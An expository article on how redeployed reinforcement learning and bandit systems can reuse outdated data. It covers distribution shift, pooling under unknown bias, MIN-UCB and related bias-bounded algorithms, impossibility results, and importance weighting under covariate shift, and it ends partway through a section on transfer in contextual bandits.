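# Reusing old data when a learning system is redeployed in a changed environment

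## Redeployed learning systems and the problem of outdated data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward by taking them and observing the results. People often deploy such a program, study what happened, revise it and deploy it again. Each deployment leaves records of what the program did and what followed. These records can save the next version much trial and error if the environment has stayed the same, but they can lead it to make worse decisions than it would have made without them if the users, the available actions or the effects of those actions have changed. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the old data to use and how to use it.

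Take a phone app that encourages walking. Several times a day it decides whether to send its user a prompt. It takes account of the time, the weather and the user's recent activity, counts the steps in the next half hour, and gradually shifts towards the prompts and moments that work. After some months the research team ends the run, drops the messages that had no effect, writes new ones and relaunches the app, this time for people with high blood pressure instead of healthy office workers. The team now holds thousands of records about other people and, in part, about other messages. (HeartSteps, a real app of this kind, has gone through four deployments.)

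Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe such a history as a cycle with three parts. During a deployment, the algorithm learns online, from each result as it arrives. Between deployments, people analyse the records offline to estimate which actions had an effect, look for better decision rules and redesign the algorithm. Then they redeploy it and the cycle starts again, although in practice the phases can overlap.

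Two conditions make the cycle hard. First, the algorithm cannot experiment much, because a person who gets too many badly timed prompts deletes the app, so old data are valuable. Second, the environment changes enough between deployments to require a new design, which makes the old data suspect. There is little to worry about where neither condition holds. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it without further learning, in a game that stayed essentially the same. A clinical trial is at the other extreme. The team often has to specify the whole algorithm in advance and cannot correct a bad choice midway without invalidating the results, so it has to make the right decision about old data before launch.

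### Basic terms

A deployment is a period in which a learning algorithm acts in an environment under a fixed design, before people revise and relaunch it. Old data are the records from earlier deployments. They are outdated where the process that produced them has since changed. The target environment is that of the current deployment, and only performance there counts.

At each decision the algorithm observes a state (such as the time of day and recent steps), picks an action (prompt or no prompt) and receives a reward, a number that measures what the designers want more of. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a bandit problem, an action yields a reward but does not affect later situations. A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner first receives features of the case, such as the user's age. In a Markov decision process (MDP),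 the action also affects the next state, with probabilities (the transition dynamics) that depend only on the current state and action. The walking app's problem is a contextual bandit if a prompt matters only for the next half hour, but an MDP if frequent prompts make people stop reading them, because today's prompt then changes the state in which tomorrow's arrives.

Regret measures the reward a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Cumulative regret is the expected total reward from always following the best policy during a deployment, minus the expected total that the algorithm collects. Simple regret is the difference in expected reward per decision between the best policy and the one chosen after learning. Suppose that message A gets 30% of users to walk and message B gets 20%. An algorithm that sends B in 200 of its 1,000 decisions and A in the rest has a cumulative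 regret of 20 walks, and if it ends by recommending A, its simple regret is zero. An algorithm that always sends A because old data favoured it has no cumulative regret while A remains better, but it cannot detect when B overtakes A.

### What can change between deployments

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into factors that can change separately. Write s for the state, o for what the algorithm observes of it, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward. Then

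p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The first factor can change on its own only at the start of an episode; after that, the state results from the previous step. The third factor covers how a machine carries out the policy, which can change with lower numerical precision, for example. Because a change in one factor leaves the others unchanged, a team that knows which factor changed can re-estimate it and keep its estimates of the others from old data. Gazi and colleagues also count growth in the sets of actions and states as a change between deployments, although the formula takes those sets as given.

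A population change alters who or what the system serves. Suppose the relaunched app has older users, but users of each age respond to a prompt as people of that age did before. This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of measured features changes but the response given those features stays the same. The old estimate for each age is still valid, but the old average over all users no longer applies. If the new users also differ in something nobody measured, such as a doctor's warning that makes them keener to walk, the estimates for each age are wrong too.

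The transition dynamics change if, for example, a phone update starts to bundle notifications and users tire of prompts more slowly. The old records still give the correct reward for a particular state, action and next state, but no longer the chance that a prompt leads to that next state. How much of the stored data becomes wrong depends heavily on the form in which the team kept it. The long-run value of a state depends on the rewards along every path that leads from it, so a change at one point can make the stored values wrong for all the states from which the system can reach that point. The raw records are wrong only at the point itself. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) assumes that the MDP stays fixed during each deployment and then changes in a few places, by any amount, before the next.

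When the team adds a new message, the action set expands. In a bandit, the old data remain valid for the old messages but contain no direct evidence about the new one. In an MDP, the old long-run values of actions may also be too low, because they were calculated as if only the old actions would be available afterwards.

The rewards change when the designers choose a new goal, such as a user's continued use of the app instead of steps in the next half hour. The old records of states, actions and next states remain valid, and the team can compute the new reward for every old decision if the app recorded the necessary data. Old data is similarly still useful in part when the measured states change. For example, if the team adds a heart-rate sensor, they can still use the earlier records to estimate the average response across heart rates, but not how the response varies with heart rate.

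A team may not know which of these has happened. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which two changes cancel out in a camera's reports. At first, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the image. The camera reports "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so they look the same until the robot moves.

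Old data can give poor results even when nothing has changed, because they may not contain all the states and actions that a good current policy needs. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this incomplete coverage from changes after data collection. The two problems call for different caution, because a sound statistical method gives wide uncertainty where coverage is thin but can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity where the environment has changed.

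### How much bias is too much

The basic trade-off appears even in estimating a single mean. Let θ be the average number of steps that a certain prompt adds in the target environment. The team has n new observations with mean θ and m old ones with mean θ + b, where b is the bias of the old data. All observations are independent and have variance σ².

The average of the new observations has an expected squared error of σ²/n, all of it noise. Full pooling averages everything together. The noise falls to σ²/(n + m), but the old observations pull the average off target by mb/(n + m), so the expected squared error is

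σ²/(n + m) + m²b²/(n + m)².

Pooling wins when this is below σ²/n. Subtracting σ²/(n + m) from both sides leaves m²b²/(n + m)² < σ²m/(n(n + m)), which simplifies to

b² < σ²(1/n + 1/m).

With σ = 1 and m = 400 old observations, the break-even bias is about 0.21 when there are n = 25 new observations and about 0.07 when there are 400. The same old data can therefore help in the first week of a deployment but do harm by the tenth. When the bias exceeds the break-even value, performance is worse with the old data than without them, which is called negative transfer. Adding more old data makes pooling less tolerant of bias, because the break-even bias shrinks towards σ/√n as m grows.

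The right-hand side of the inequality is also the variance of the difference between the old and new means, so the break-even bias is exactly one standard error of that difference. A bias this small is hard to detect reliably. With normal errors, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect it about one time in six. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, find a similar threshold for medical studies. An analyst who knew the bias could do about as well as possible by pooling a randomised trial with observational records when the bias is below roughly one standard error of the trial's estimate, and by using the trial alone otherwise.

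Nobody has to choose between full pooling and none. The weight on the old mean that gives the smallest expected squared error is

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/m + b²),

with the remaining 1 − w on the new mean. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the general version, which allows the two estimates to be correlated. For σ = 1, n = 25 and m = 400 the formulas yield these expected squared errors:

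| Old bias b | New data only | Full pooling | Best weight on old mean | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.76 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.48 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.224 | 0.14 | 0.035 |

At the best weight, old data never increase the expected error, but calculating that weight requires knowing the size of b. A team that also knew the sign of b could subtract it from the old mean instead. The obvious estimate of b is the old mean minus the new mean, but its variance, σ²/n + σ²/m, is larger than the new mean's variance. As Oberst and colleagues point out, estimating the bias is then at least as hard as estimating θ, and without outside information no method can do better than the new data alone at every possible b.

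One kind of outside information is a bias bound, a number known in advance to be at least as large as the size of b. If the team can justify a bound of 0.2 in the example above, it can use 0.2 in place of b and give the old mean a weight of 0.48. This guarantees an expected squared error of at most 0.021, instead of 0.040. The team has to base the bound on knowledge of the users and the app, because it cannot derive one from the data.

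Whether data are biased depends on the target, and the newer data may be the biased ones. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) applies the same weighting to trials that the pandemic interrupted. It treats observations from before the pandemic as unbiased and those from during it as possibly biased.

### Ways to reuse old data

Practical methods differ mainly in how they weight old records and in whether they weight whole datasets or individual records.

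- Pooling treats old and new records as one dataset.
- Reweighting counts each old record more or less according to how typical it is of the target environment.
- A prior turns the old data into a starting belief, with a stated uncertainty, which new data then revise.
- A window keeps the most recent records and drops the rest.
- Replay stores old transitions and mixes them into the training of the new version.
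- A simulator is a model built from old data, in which designers try out candidate algorithms before launch.

Each of these still requires a judgement about what has changed. A window, for instance, treats age as a sign that data is outdated. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that age becomes a poorer guide when the dynamics recur, because old transitions then fit the present again. An app relaunched every winter might do better with last winter's records than with last summer's. Gazi and colleagues find little systematic understanding of what happens when old data is used to choose or initialise an algorithm after the environment has changed.

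### The relation to continual learning

Much continual learning research addresses a different problem. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) describes the usual setting, in which a neural network trains on a sequence of tasks, has little or no access to data from the earlier ones, and has to do well on all of them. Training on the latest task overwrites the connection weights that served the previous tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. One of the earliest remedies was to replay stored samples from the old tasks.

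A redeployed system has almost the opposite problem. Its records are intact and only its performance in the target environment matters, so the risk is that it keeps using information that is no longer true. Replay preserves a network's performance on old tasks, which can harm the network if those tasks will not recur.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. This defines the subject by the problem instead of by the weaknesses of neural networks. To make the definition exact, the paper treats an agent as any function from the history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. The designer picks a basis, which is a set of simpler agents such as all fixed policies, and a more complicated agent amounts to a rule for switching among members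 of the basis as experience comes in. An agent has stopped learning if, after some history that can actually occur, it behaves like one member of the basis forever. A continual learning agent never does this, and a problem is continual, relative to the basis, if every optimal agent is a continual learning agent.

Their example environment switches among ten MDPs with probability 0.001 at each step, with no signal of which one is active. They ran Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, 250 times in two versions. The version with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than the one whose step size shrank to zero. The step size effectively determines how much old data count. At 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the previous estimate, so all data more than 22 updates old together carry about a tenth of the weight. A step size of 1/k at the k-th update would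 weight all past results equally, as full pooling does.

The definition is of limited use here because it settles only whether to keep learning, not which records to learn from. Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the chosen basis, and Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, a different basis makes the same problem non-continual. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) say that the field has no consensus definition. They would give up the MDP altogether, because an agent in the real world can never return to an earlier situation. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* uses a compromise model in which each deployment has a fixed MDP, and hence a best fixed policy.

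Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, draw practical advice from the definition. They criticise "train-then-fix", their term for training a policy, freezing it at launch and retraining it when performance has fallen too far. They argue that a system should keep learning after launch if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and its environment is too complex for it to find an optimal policy. They give four reasons why such an environment keeps changing. The system's own actions alter it, as when recommendations change people's tastes; outside conditions shift; people revise their goals; and situations arise that training did not include.

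Behdin and colleagues draw part of their evidence from two companies. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and takes one and a half to two hours to go from deployment to fresh data for the next update. It reached a 28% higher acceptance rate while showing 21% fewer suggestions. The ride service Lyft let its algorithm for matching drivers to riders update itself from live results, and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue. As presented, neither comparison keeps the algorithm the same and changes only whether it continues to learn, so the figures are stronger evidence about these two systems than for the general thesis. Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining is itself a learning rule, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, rather than the system.

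Cursor Tab also shows how much the value of old data depends on the supply of new data. Its training method needs records produced by the current policy, so each update makes the previous records stale even if programmers' habits haven't changed. Discarding them loses little because hundreds of millions of new records arrive each day. For a single mean with n = 400 million and at least as many old records, the break-even bias is below 0.0001σ, and almost any real change exceeds that. A walking app with a few dozen observations per user has too little new data to discard old records so freely.

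### Kinds of evidence

Theorems show what a method guarantees in every environment that meets certain assumptions, and they can prove that some goals are unattainable. They cannot show that a particular app meets those assumptions, and a worst-case guarantee may be far from typical performance.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher makes the change, knows its size, and can run the same algorithm with and without old data. This is the clearest way to establish cause, but the results cover only the changes tested. In published benchmarks and their own experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed and that no method was best in every case.

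Studies of dated real-world data use records from one period to make predictions or decisions for a later one. The changes between periods are real and their size is realistic, but researchers don't control them, so it is often unclear why performance drops. The logs also contain results only for actions that someone took.

Reports from deployed systems are the most relevant to the practical question, because the reused data affect live decisions. To isolate the effect of those data, a team would have to run a second version that starts without them, which would leave its users worse off. The team can't use regret to measure the effect either. Gazi and colleagues note that nobody can observe regret in a real deployment, since that would require already knowing the best policy.

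## Theory: one old dataset of unknown bias

A learning algorithm's estimates determine which actions it takes, and so which new data it collects. If old data make a good message look bad, the app may stop sending it and never discover the mistake. A team that estimates a single mean avoids this problem because it keeps receiving new observations, which gradually correct any error from the old ones. The theory is most complete for a bandit with a few actions and one old dataset, where each action's old mean may differ from its current mean by an unknown amount.

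### The upper confidence bound rule

Most of this work builds on the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002. For each action the algorithm calculates a plausible upper limit on the mean reward, and then it picks the action with the highest limit. If it has picked an action n times and received an average reward of x̄, the limit is

UCB = x̄ + √(2L/n).

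The formula assumes that rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. L is a logarithm that grows slowly during the deployment and keeps the chance of a wrong limit small.

An action has a high limit either because its past rewards were high or because the algorithm has rarely tried it. In the second case, picking it adds data, which shrinks the margin √(2L/n). If an action's mean reward is Δ below that of the best action, the algorithm stops picking it roughly when its margin falls below Δ/2, which takes 8L/Δ² picks. Each pick adds Δ to cumulative regret, so over T decisions the action contributes an amount of order (log T)/Δ.

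### Old data from an unchanged environment

In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) gave bandit algorithms observations collected before the start. They found that old data of order log T is enough to stop regret from growing with T, and they tested their algorithms on detecting malicious web addresses. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) write the improved guarantee for an inferior action with m old samples as a regret of order max((log T)/Δ − mΔ, 0). Each old sample saves the algorithm one pick of that action, which would have added Δ to the regret.

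Loading every old record at the start can waste storage and computing time, particularly if most of the records concern poor actions. *Artificial Replay* (Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022) instead starts the algorithm with no data. Whenever the algorithm picks an action that has an unused old record, it receives the reward from that record and chooses again. It acts in the real world only when its chosen action has no unused records left. If UCB needs 300 samples to rule out an action that has 10,000 old records, the other 9,700 are never used.

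Replay provably makes the same choices as loading all the old data, provided that extra data about other actions would not change the algorithm's current pick. When the algorithm takes a real action, all the unread records concern other actions, so reading them would not change its choice. UCB meets the condition if its upper confidence bounds can fall but never rise. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, does not meet it, although replay still saved storage and time with that algorithm in tests on real poaching data. Replay does not protect against bias, because an algorithm that makes the same choices as one with all the old data also makes the same mistakes.

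### The impossibility result

Cheung and Lyu prove that no policy using the data alone can both beat UCB when the old data are accurate and match UCB when they are not. Their proof compares two bandits that produce identical old data but have different best actions.

Suppose an app will make a million decisions between two messages, with rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. When the old data were collected, message 1 had a mean reward of 0 and message 2 a mean of −0.1. In world A, nothing has changed since then. In world B, message 2 has improved to +0.1 and is now the better one. Without the old data, the lowest regret a reliable policy can approach in the long run is about 2(log T)/Δ, where T is the number of decisions and Δ is the gap between the two current means. This is roughly 280 in either world.

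1. Suppose a policy trusts the old data so much that in world A it sends message 2 only 50 times on average. Its regret there is 5.
2. Only those 50 messages can reveal which world the app is in. The old data have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the results of message 1. For normal rewards, each use of message 2 provides 0.2²/2 = 0.02 units of information (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two reward distributions), which makes 1 unit in total.
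3. With so little information, the policy must behave similarly in both worlds. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the chance that it mostly sends message 2 in world A plus the chance that it mostly sends message 1 in world B is at least ½e⁻¹, or 0.18. The first chance is at most 0.0001, because 50 is such a small part of a million.
4. In world B, the policy therefore has about an 18% chance or more of sending message 1 at least 500,000 times, at a cost of 0.1 each time. Its expected regret is at least 9,200.

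The policy saves about 270 in world A and loses at least 8,900 in world B, compared with the 280 it could have had in both.

In the general result, message 2 is worse by T^(−β) in world A, where β is between 0 and ½, and UCB has regret of order T^β log T. If a policy reduces that regret in world A by a factor of T^ε, for any ε between 0 and β, there is a world B with the same old data in which the policy's regret is at least of order T^(1−β). This exceeds √T, while UCB's regret in world B is still at most of order T^β log T.

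The argument does not depend on the number of old records. Infinitely many would reveal the old means exactly, but not whether those means still hold. The policy also cannot rely on new data to reveal the change, because it saves regret in world A by not sending the message it would need to test.

### MIN-UCB

The way out is to give the policy a bias bound V for each action's mean reward. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two upper limits. The first is the ordinary UCB from new data. The second pools n new samples with mean x̄ and m old samples with mean ȳ, and adds a penalty for bias:

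pooled UCB = (n·x̄ + m·ȳ)/(n + m) + √(2L/(n + m)) + V·m/(n + m).

The penalty is the most a bias of V can shift the pooled mean, so if V is valid, both limits are valid with high probability and the algorithm can safely use the smaller one for each action. With V = ∞, the algorithm reduces to ordinary UCB.

Suppose L = 10, an action has 1,000 old samples, and its old and new sample means happen to be equal. The pooled limit is then lower when

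V < ((n + m)/m) · (√(2L/n) − √(2L/(n + m))).

| New samples | Margin from new data | Pooled margin before penalty | Old data tighten the limit if V is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.447 | 0.135 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.03 |

More old data would not help much at the bottom of the table. With 5,000 new samples, V would have to be below 0.063 for even an unlimited amount of old data to be useful. MIN-UCB repeats this comparison at every decision, so it can use an action's old data early in a deployment and ignore them later without a preset switching time.

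### How much regret the old data save

The saving depends on the direction of the bias as well as its size. For an inferior action, let

ω = V + (old mean − current mean),

which lies between 0 and 2V. MIN-UCB's regret from that action is of order max((log T)/Δ − S, Δ), where the saving S is

S = mΔ(1 − ω/Δ)² if ω < Δ, and 0 otherwise.

With Δ = 0.3, V = 0.1 and m = 1,000, the saving is 133 if the old data are unbiased. It rises to 300 if they understate the action's mean by 0.1, because the algorithm correctly rejects the action sooner, and falls to 33 if they overstate it by 0.1. Cheung and Lyu also prove a lower bound with almost the same saving term, so no other policy can do much better given the same information.

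These formulas describe how regret grows but predict its size poorly. With 10,000 decisions and four actions, three of them 0.3 worse than the best, the explicit version of the bound without old data is about 12,700, although no policy could lose more than 3,000.

A second pair of bounds covers the hardest possible gaps between actions. With K actions and m old samples of each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is of order

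min{ √(KT), T/√(T/K + m) + VT }.

For K = 4 and T = m = 10,000, the first term is 200 and the second is 89 + 10,000V, so old data improve the guarantee only if V is below about 0.011. This is far stricter than ω < 0.3 in the previous example. A moderate bias does little harm when one action is clearly the best, but it can reverse the ranking of two actions that are almost equal.

Cheung and Lyu simulated four actions with current means of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the first set of simulations, each action had 10,000 old samples, with means of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the best action looked worst in the old data. MIN-UCB still did well when V was small. With V = 0.1, for instance, the old data rule out a current mean above 0.7 for any inferior action, and new data soon showed that the first action's mean was higher. As V rose towards 0.6, MIN-UCB performed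 like ordinary UCB. Two algorithms that always pooled the old and new data, one with the bias penalty and one without, were less stable.

The second set of simulations raised the first action's old mean to 0.5 and varied the number of old samples from 1,000 to 3,000. More old data brought a larger improvement over UCB when V was 0.1 for the inferior actions, but made little difference when V was 0.3. The formula predicts this, because ω is 0.2 in the first case, below the gap of 0.3, and 0.4 in the second, above it. All these simulations gave the algorithm a valid V, so they show how useful such a bound is but not how easily a team could find one.

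### Is this only a worst case?

Nobody chooses a team's environment to defeat its algorithm, and a change like the one in world B may be rare. In the example above, trusting the old data helps on average only if world B has a probability below about 3%. A team that can put probabilities on possible biases can express them as a Bayesian prior and accept a loss in unlikely worlds.

The objection fails for a team that wants a guarantee, because protecting against world B also gives up savings from the old data in world A. Cheung and Lyu's lower bound applies to each environment separately and covers every policy whose regret stays below a fixed power of T for all biases up to V. In world A the gap is 0.1 and the old data are accurate, so ω = V. If such a policy must withstand biases of 0.2, its saving in world A is zero to leading order. Without a bias bound, a team has to choose between a policy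 that is safe in every world and one that benefits from old data in the likely ones.

Some algorithms need no bias bound, but their guarantees can be weaker. ARROW-CB (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tries several relative weights for old and new data. Cheung and Lyu calculate that its guarantee for a simple bandit is at best of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For K = 4 actions and T = 10,000 decisions, that is about 740, compared with 200 for √(KT), again ignoring constants and logarithms. ARROW-CB can improve on purely online methods in contextual bandits, where the learner must choose among a large set of policies.

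### Identifying the best action

Sometimes the aim is to choose one action reliably after as few new samples as possible, as in a clinical trial that compares treatments. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) study this problem in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*. The algorithm must name the best action with probability at least 1 − δ. Without old data, it needs on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² samples for each inferior action. They prove a similar impossibility result, except that the old data in their two worlds have different distributions. The algorithm can detect this difference but cannot tell whether the old data are helpful or misleading.

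The LUCB-H algorithm also needs lower limits on the means, because it has to show that the leading action beats the others. It takes the smaller of the two upper limits, as MIN-UCB does, and the larger of the two lower limits. In each round it samples the two actions with the highest upper limits, and it stops when the leader's lower limit reaches the other's upper limit. If ω is below Δ/4, the old data save about m(1 − 4ω/Δ) samples per inferior action. Otherwise, no saving is guaranteed. The condition on ω is four times as strict as MIN-UCB's.

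In simulations with five actions and 1,000 trials per setting, LUCB-H needed far fewer new samples than the same algorithm without old data when the old data exaggerated the best action's lead. It needed about as many when the old data favoured the wrong action. In the main comparison, the helpful old data understated every inferior action by exactly V, which makes ω zero and is the most favourable case possible.

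Yang and colleagues also tested invalid bias bounds. LUCB-H remained competitive when the true bias was 0.2 but V was set to 0.1 or 0.15 for the inferior actions. But when V was too small for the best action, LUCB-H could do worse than the version without old data. An upper limit that is too low for an inferior action only speeds up its rejection, but for the best action it can stop the sampling that would correct the error. A V that was too large only removed the benefit of the old data. Since a team does not know in advance which action is best, it should choose a generous V for every action that could plausibly be the best.

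### When the direction of the bias matters

In a linear contextual bandit, the expected reward is a sum of the features of the user and the action, weighted by an unknown vector θ. The usual bias bound ρ is an upper limit on the distance between the old and current θ. In *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that ρ alone is too crude a description of the bias. They prove that with d features, the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least of order min{ρT, √(dT)}, even for a learner that knows the old θ exactly.

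They construct three bandits with the same old data and the same ρ. In one, a fixed action is always optimal, so a policy that always picks it has no regret. In the other two, the learner has to find out whether a hidden bias is positive or negative. For deployment lengths T up to order 1/ρ², every policy has regret proportional to T in at least one of these two. The learner therefore cannot determine from ρ which case applies.

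Their alternative is to bound the bias separately in each direction. They use a matrix M and require

(θ − θ_old)ᵀ M (θ − θ_old) ≤ ρ².

Suppose a team is confident that the effect of rain has hardly changed but unsure about the effect of age. If M has 100 on its diagonal for rain and 1 for age, with zeros elsewhere, and ρ = 0.2, then the weight for rain may have changed by up to 0.02 and the weight for age by up to 0.2. A single distance bound would have to allow 0.2 for both. The bias matters only if it affects comparisons between actions. If everyone walks more in summer whichever message they receive, the old rewards are biased but the ranking of messages is still right.

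The resulting algorithm again uses the smaller of two upper limits, now with a penalty that depends on the direction. Its regret is at most order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. If the old data are unbiased and cover all but r directions well, regret falls to order √(rT), which is five times smaller for d = 100 and r = 4. In simulations with five actions and five features, the difference between the old and current vectors ranged from slight to severe, and the ranking of the algorithms agreed with the theory.

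Han and colleagues also estimate the bias bound from the data during the deployment, by adding the margins of error of the old and new estimates to the observed difference between them. This does not avoid the impossibility result. If a team calculates V this way for MIN-UCB from the same data in a bandit without features, the pooled limit is never lower than the limit from new data, so the old data never help. In the linear problem, their theorem guarantees the smaller of the online rate and a rate that depends on how the deployment turns out. The team therefore keeps the online guarantee but has no guarantee in advance that the old data will help.

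### Bias from the way data were recorded

Old data can be biased even if nothing has changed since it was collected. *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (Huang and Wu, 2024) considers two causes. Confounding occurs when something unrecorded affected both the choice of action and the reward, as when staff sent a message mainly to people who already seemed keen. Selection bias occurs when a record's chance of entering the dataset depends on its contents.

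Huang and Wu calculate a range that must contain each action's true mean, then cap the action's upper confidence bound (UCB) at the top of that range. To see how such a range can arise, suppose an app logged the results of 90% of its prompts, and 30% of those led to a walk. Between none and all of the missing 10% may also have led to a walk, so the true rate is between 27% and 37%. Huang and Wu apply similar reasoning to a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They break the effect of an action into factors, compute those that the data determine, and allow the others to take any value from 0 to 1. A second method brings in another variable and takes the extremes over its possible values. They keep the tighter of the two methods' limits.

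A valid cap can only help, and it does help when an inferior action's cap is below the best action's mean. In a simulation, selective recording left about 15,000 of 30,000 records. The calculated ranges contained the true mean for all 16 user profiles shown. Over 100 runs, the capped algorithm had the lowest regret. Two versions that started from uncorrected or partly corrected old estimates did worse than the version with no old data, so negative transfer occurred even though the environment had not changed. The simulation used a single known causal graph. A real team would have to defend its own graph and allow separately for any changes since the data were collected.

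### Where a bias bound could come from

The impossibility result means that tuning V on the current deployment's data cannot guarantee a gain. Cheung and Lyu cite other work that constructs similar bounds from machine-learning estimates or by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out data. In a healthcare case study by Chen, Shi and Pu, a wide range of values performed about equally well, which suggests that small errors in V may matter little. However, estimates and cross-validation can only detect changes that appear in the available data. Yang and colleagues suggest using earlier logs and expert knowledge to choose V.

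A team that has redeployed several times can estimate how much each action's mean changed between past deployments and use the largest change as V. HeartSteps has had four deployments, which give at most three such changes. If the next change is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by size, it has a one in four chance of exceeding all three. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 19 past changes. Sampling noise in the old means adds further error, and past changes are less reliable for predicting the effect of a redesign unlike any before it.

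Knowledge of how the system works can give a tighter bound. If the team only rewrote a message's greeting, it might argue that the response rate cannot have moved by more than two percentage points. The team can also run a small randomised pilot before launch, but 400 uses of a message with rewards of standard deviation 1 still leave a 95% margin of about 0.1 on its current mean, which is wider than the V of about 0.03 that the table above requires for an action with 5,000 new samples.

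## Theory: changed populations

A bias bound limits how much old rewards can differ from current ones, whatever the cause. If the cause is a change in who uses the system, a team can sometimes do better than rely on this bound, by correcting old averages for the new mix of measured features. It can't make this correction if the new users also differ in something nobody measured.

### Reweighting old records

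Let x stand for a user's measured features, and let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the shares of users with those features in the old and new populations. Under covariate shift these shares differ, but the distribution of rewards for each x and each action stays the same. Write r(x) for an action's mean reward among people with features x. Its average over the new population is

Σ p_new(x) · r(x) = Σ p_old(x) · [p_new(x)/p_old(x)] · r(x).

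The right-hand side is an average over the old population in which each person counts w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose 80% of 1,000 old records come from young users and 20% from older ones, while the new population is 30% young and 70% older. A young user's record gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and an older user's gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If a prompt adds 100 steps for young users and 40 for older ones, the unweighted average effect in the old records is 88 steps. The weighted average is 58, which matches the average effect in the new population.

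Weighting removes the bias but adds noise, because a minority of the records now has most of the total weight. If rewards have variance σ² within each group, the weighted mean has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted mean of (Σw)²/Σw² records would have the same variance, so this number is the effective sample size. Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 2,562, so the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 390.

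Because only 200 records came from older users, adding more records from young users could not raise the effective sample size above 408. If just 10 of the 1,000 records came from older users, each would have a weight of 70 and the effective sample size would be about 20. If none did, the weight would be undefined, and reweighting could not supply the missing responses.

An algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for each age group does not need weights, because its old estimates are still right. Weights matter when the model is too simple to match the truth, as when it uses a single average for everyone or fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The best simple model depends on which people it has to fit. Shimodaira proved in 2000 that, in large samples, these weights are optimal if the model is wrong and equal weights are optimal if it is right.

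### What overlap is worth

A contextual bandit algorithm has to learn which action suits each kind of user, so old records are most useful if they cover the users for whom the choice is hard. In *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, Cai, Cai and Li (2022) calculate how far old data can reduce regret under covariate shift.

The theory assumes that similar users respond similarly. If two users' features are a distance r apart, an action's mean reward differs between them by at most a constant times r^β, where β is at most 1. Another parameter, α, describes how rare close decisions are. The share of new users for whom the mean rewards of the two best actions differ by less than δ is at most a constant times δ^α.

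Two more numbers describe the old data. The first, the transfer exponent γ, measures how much the earlier users overlap with the new ones. It is the smallest number such that, within any distance r of any type of new user, the share of earlier users is at least a constant times r^γ times the share of new users. Suppose that new users are spread evenly along a feature x that runs from 0 to 1, while the density of earlier users is proportional to x^γ. With γ = 1, the range below 0.1 contains 10% of the new users but only 1% of the earlier ones. With γ = 4, it contains only one in 100,000 of the earlier users. If the density of earlier users is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of the density of new ones, γ is 0 and the shift makes the old data less useful by only a constant factor.

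The exploration coefficient κ measures how widely the old policy tried the actions. It is the number of actions times the lowest probability the old policy gave any action for any type of new user. A policy that chose actions uniformly at random has κ = 1, and one that never tried some action for some type of new user has κ = 0.

With m old records, d features and T new decisions, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve is of order

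T · (T + (κm)^((d+2β)/(d+2β+γ)))^(−β(1+α)/(d+2β)).

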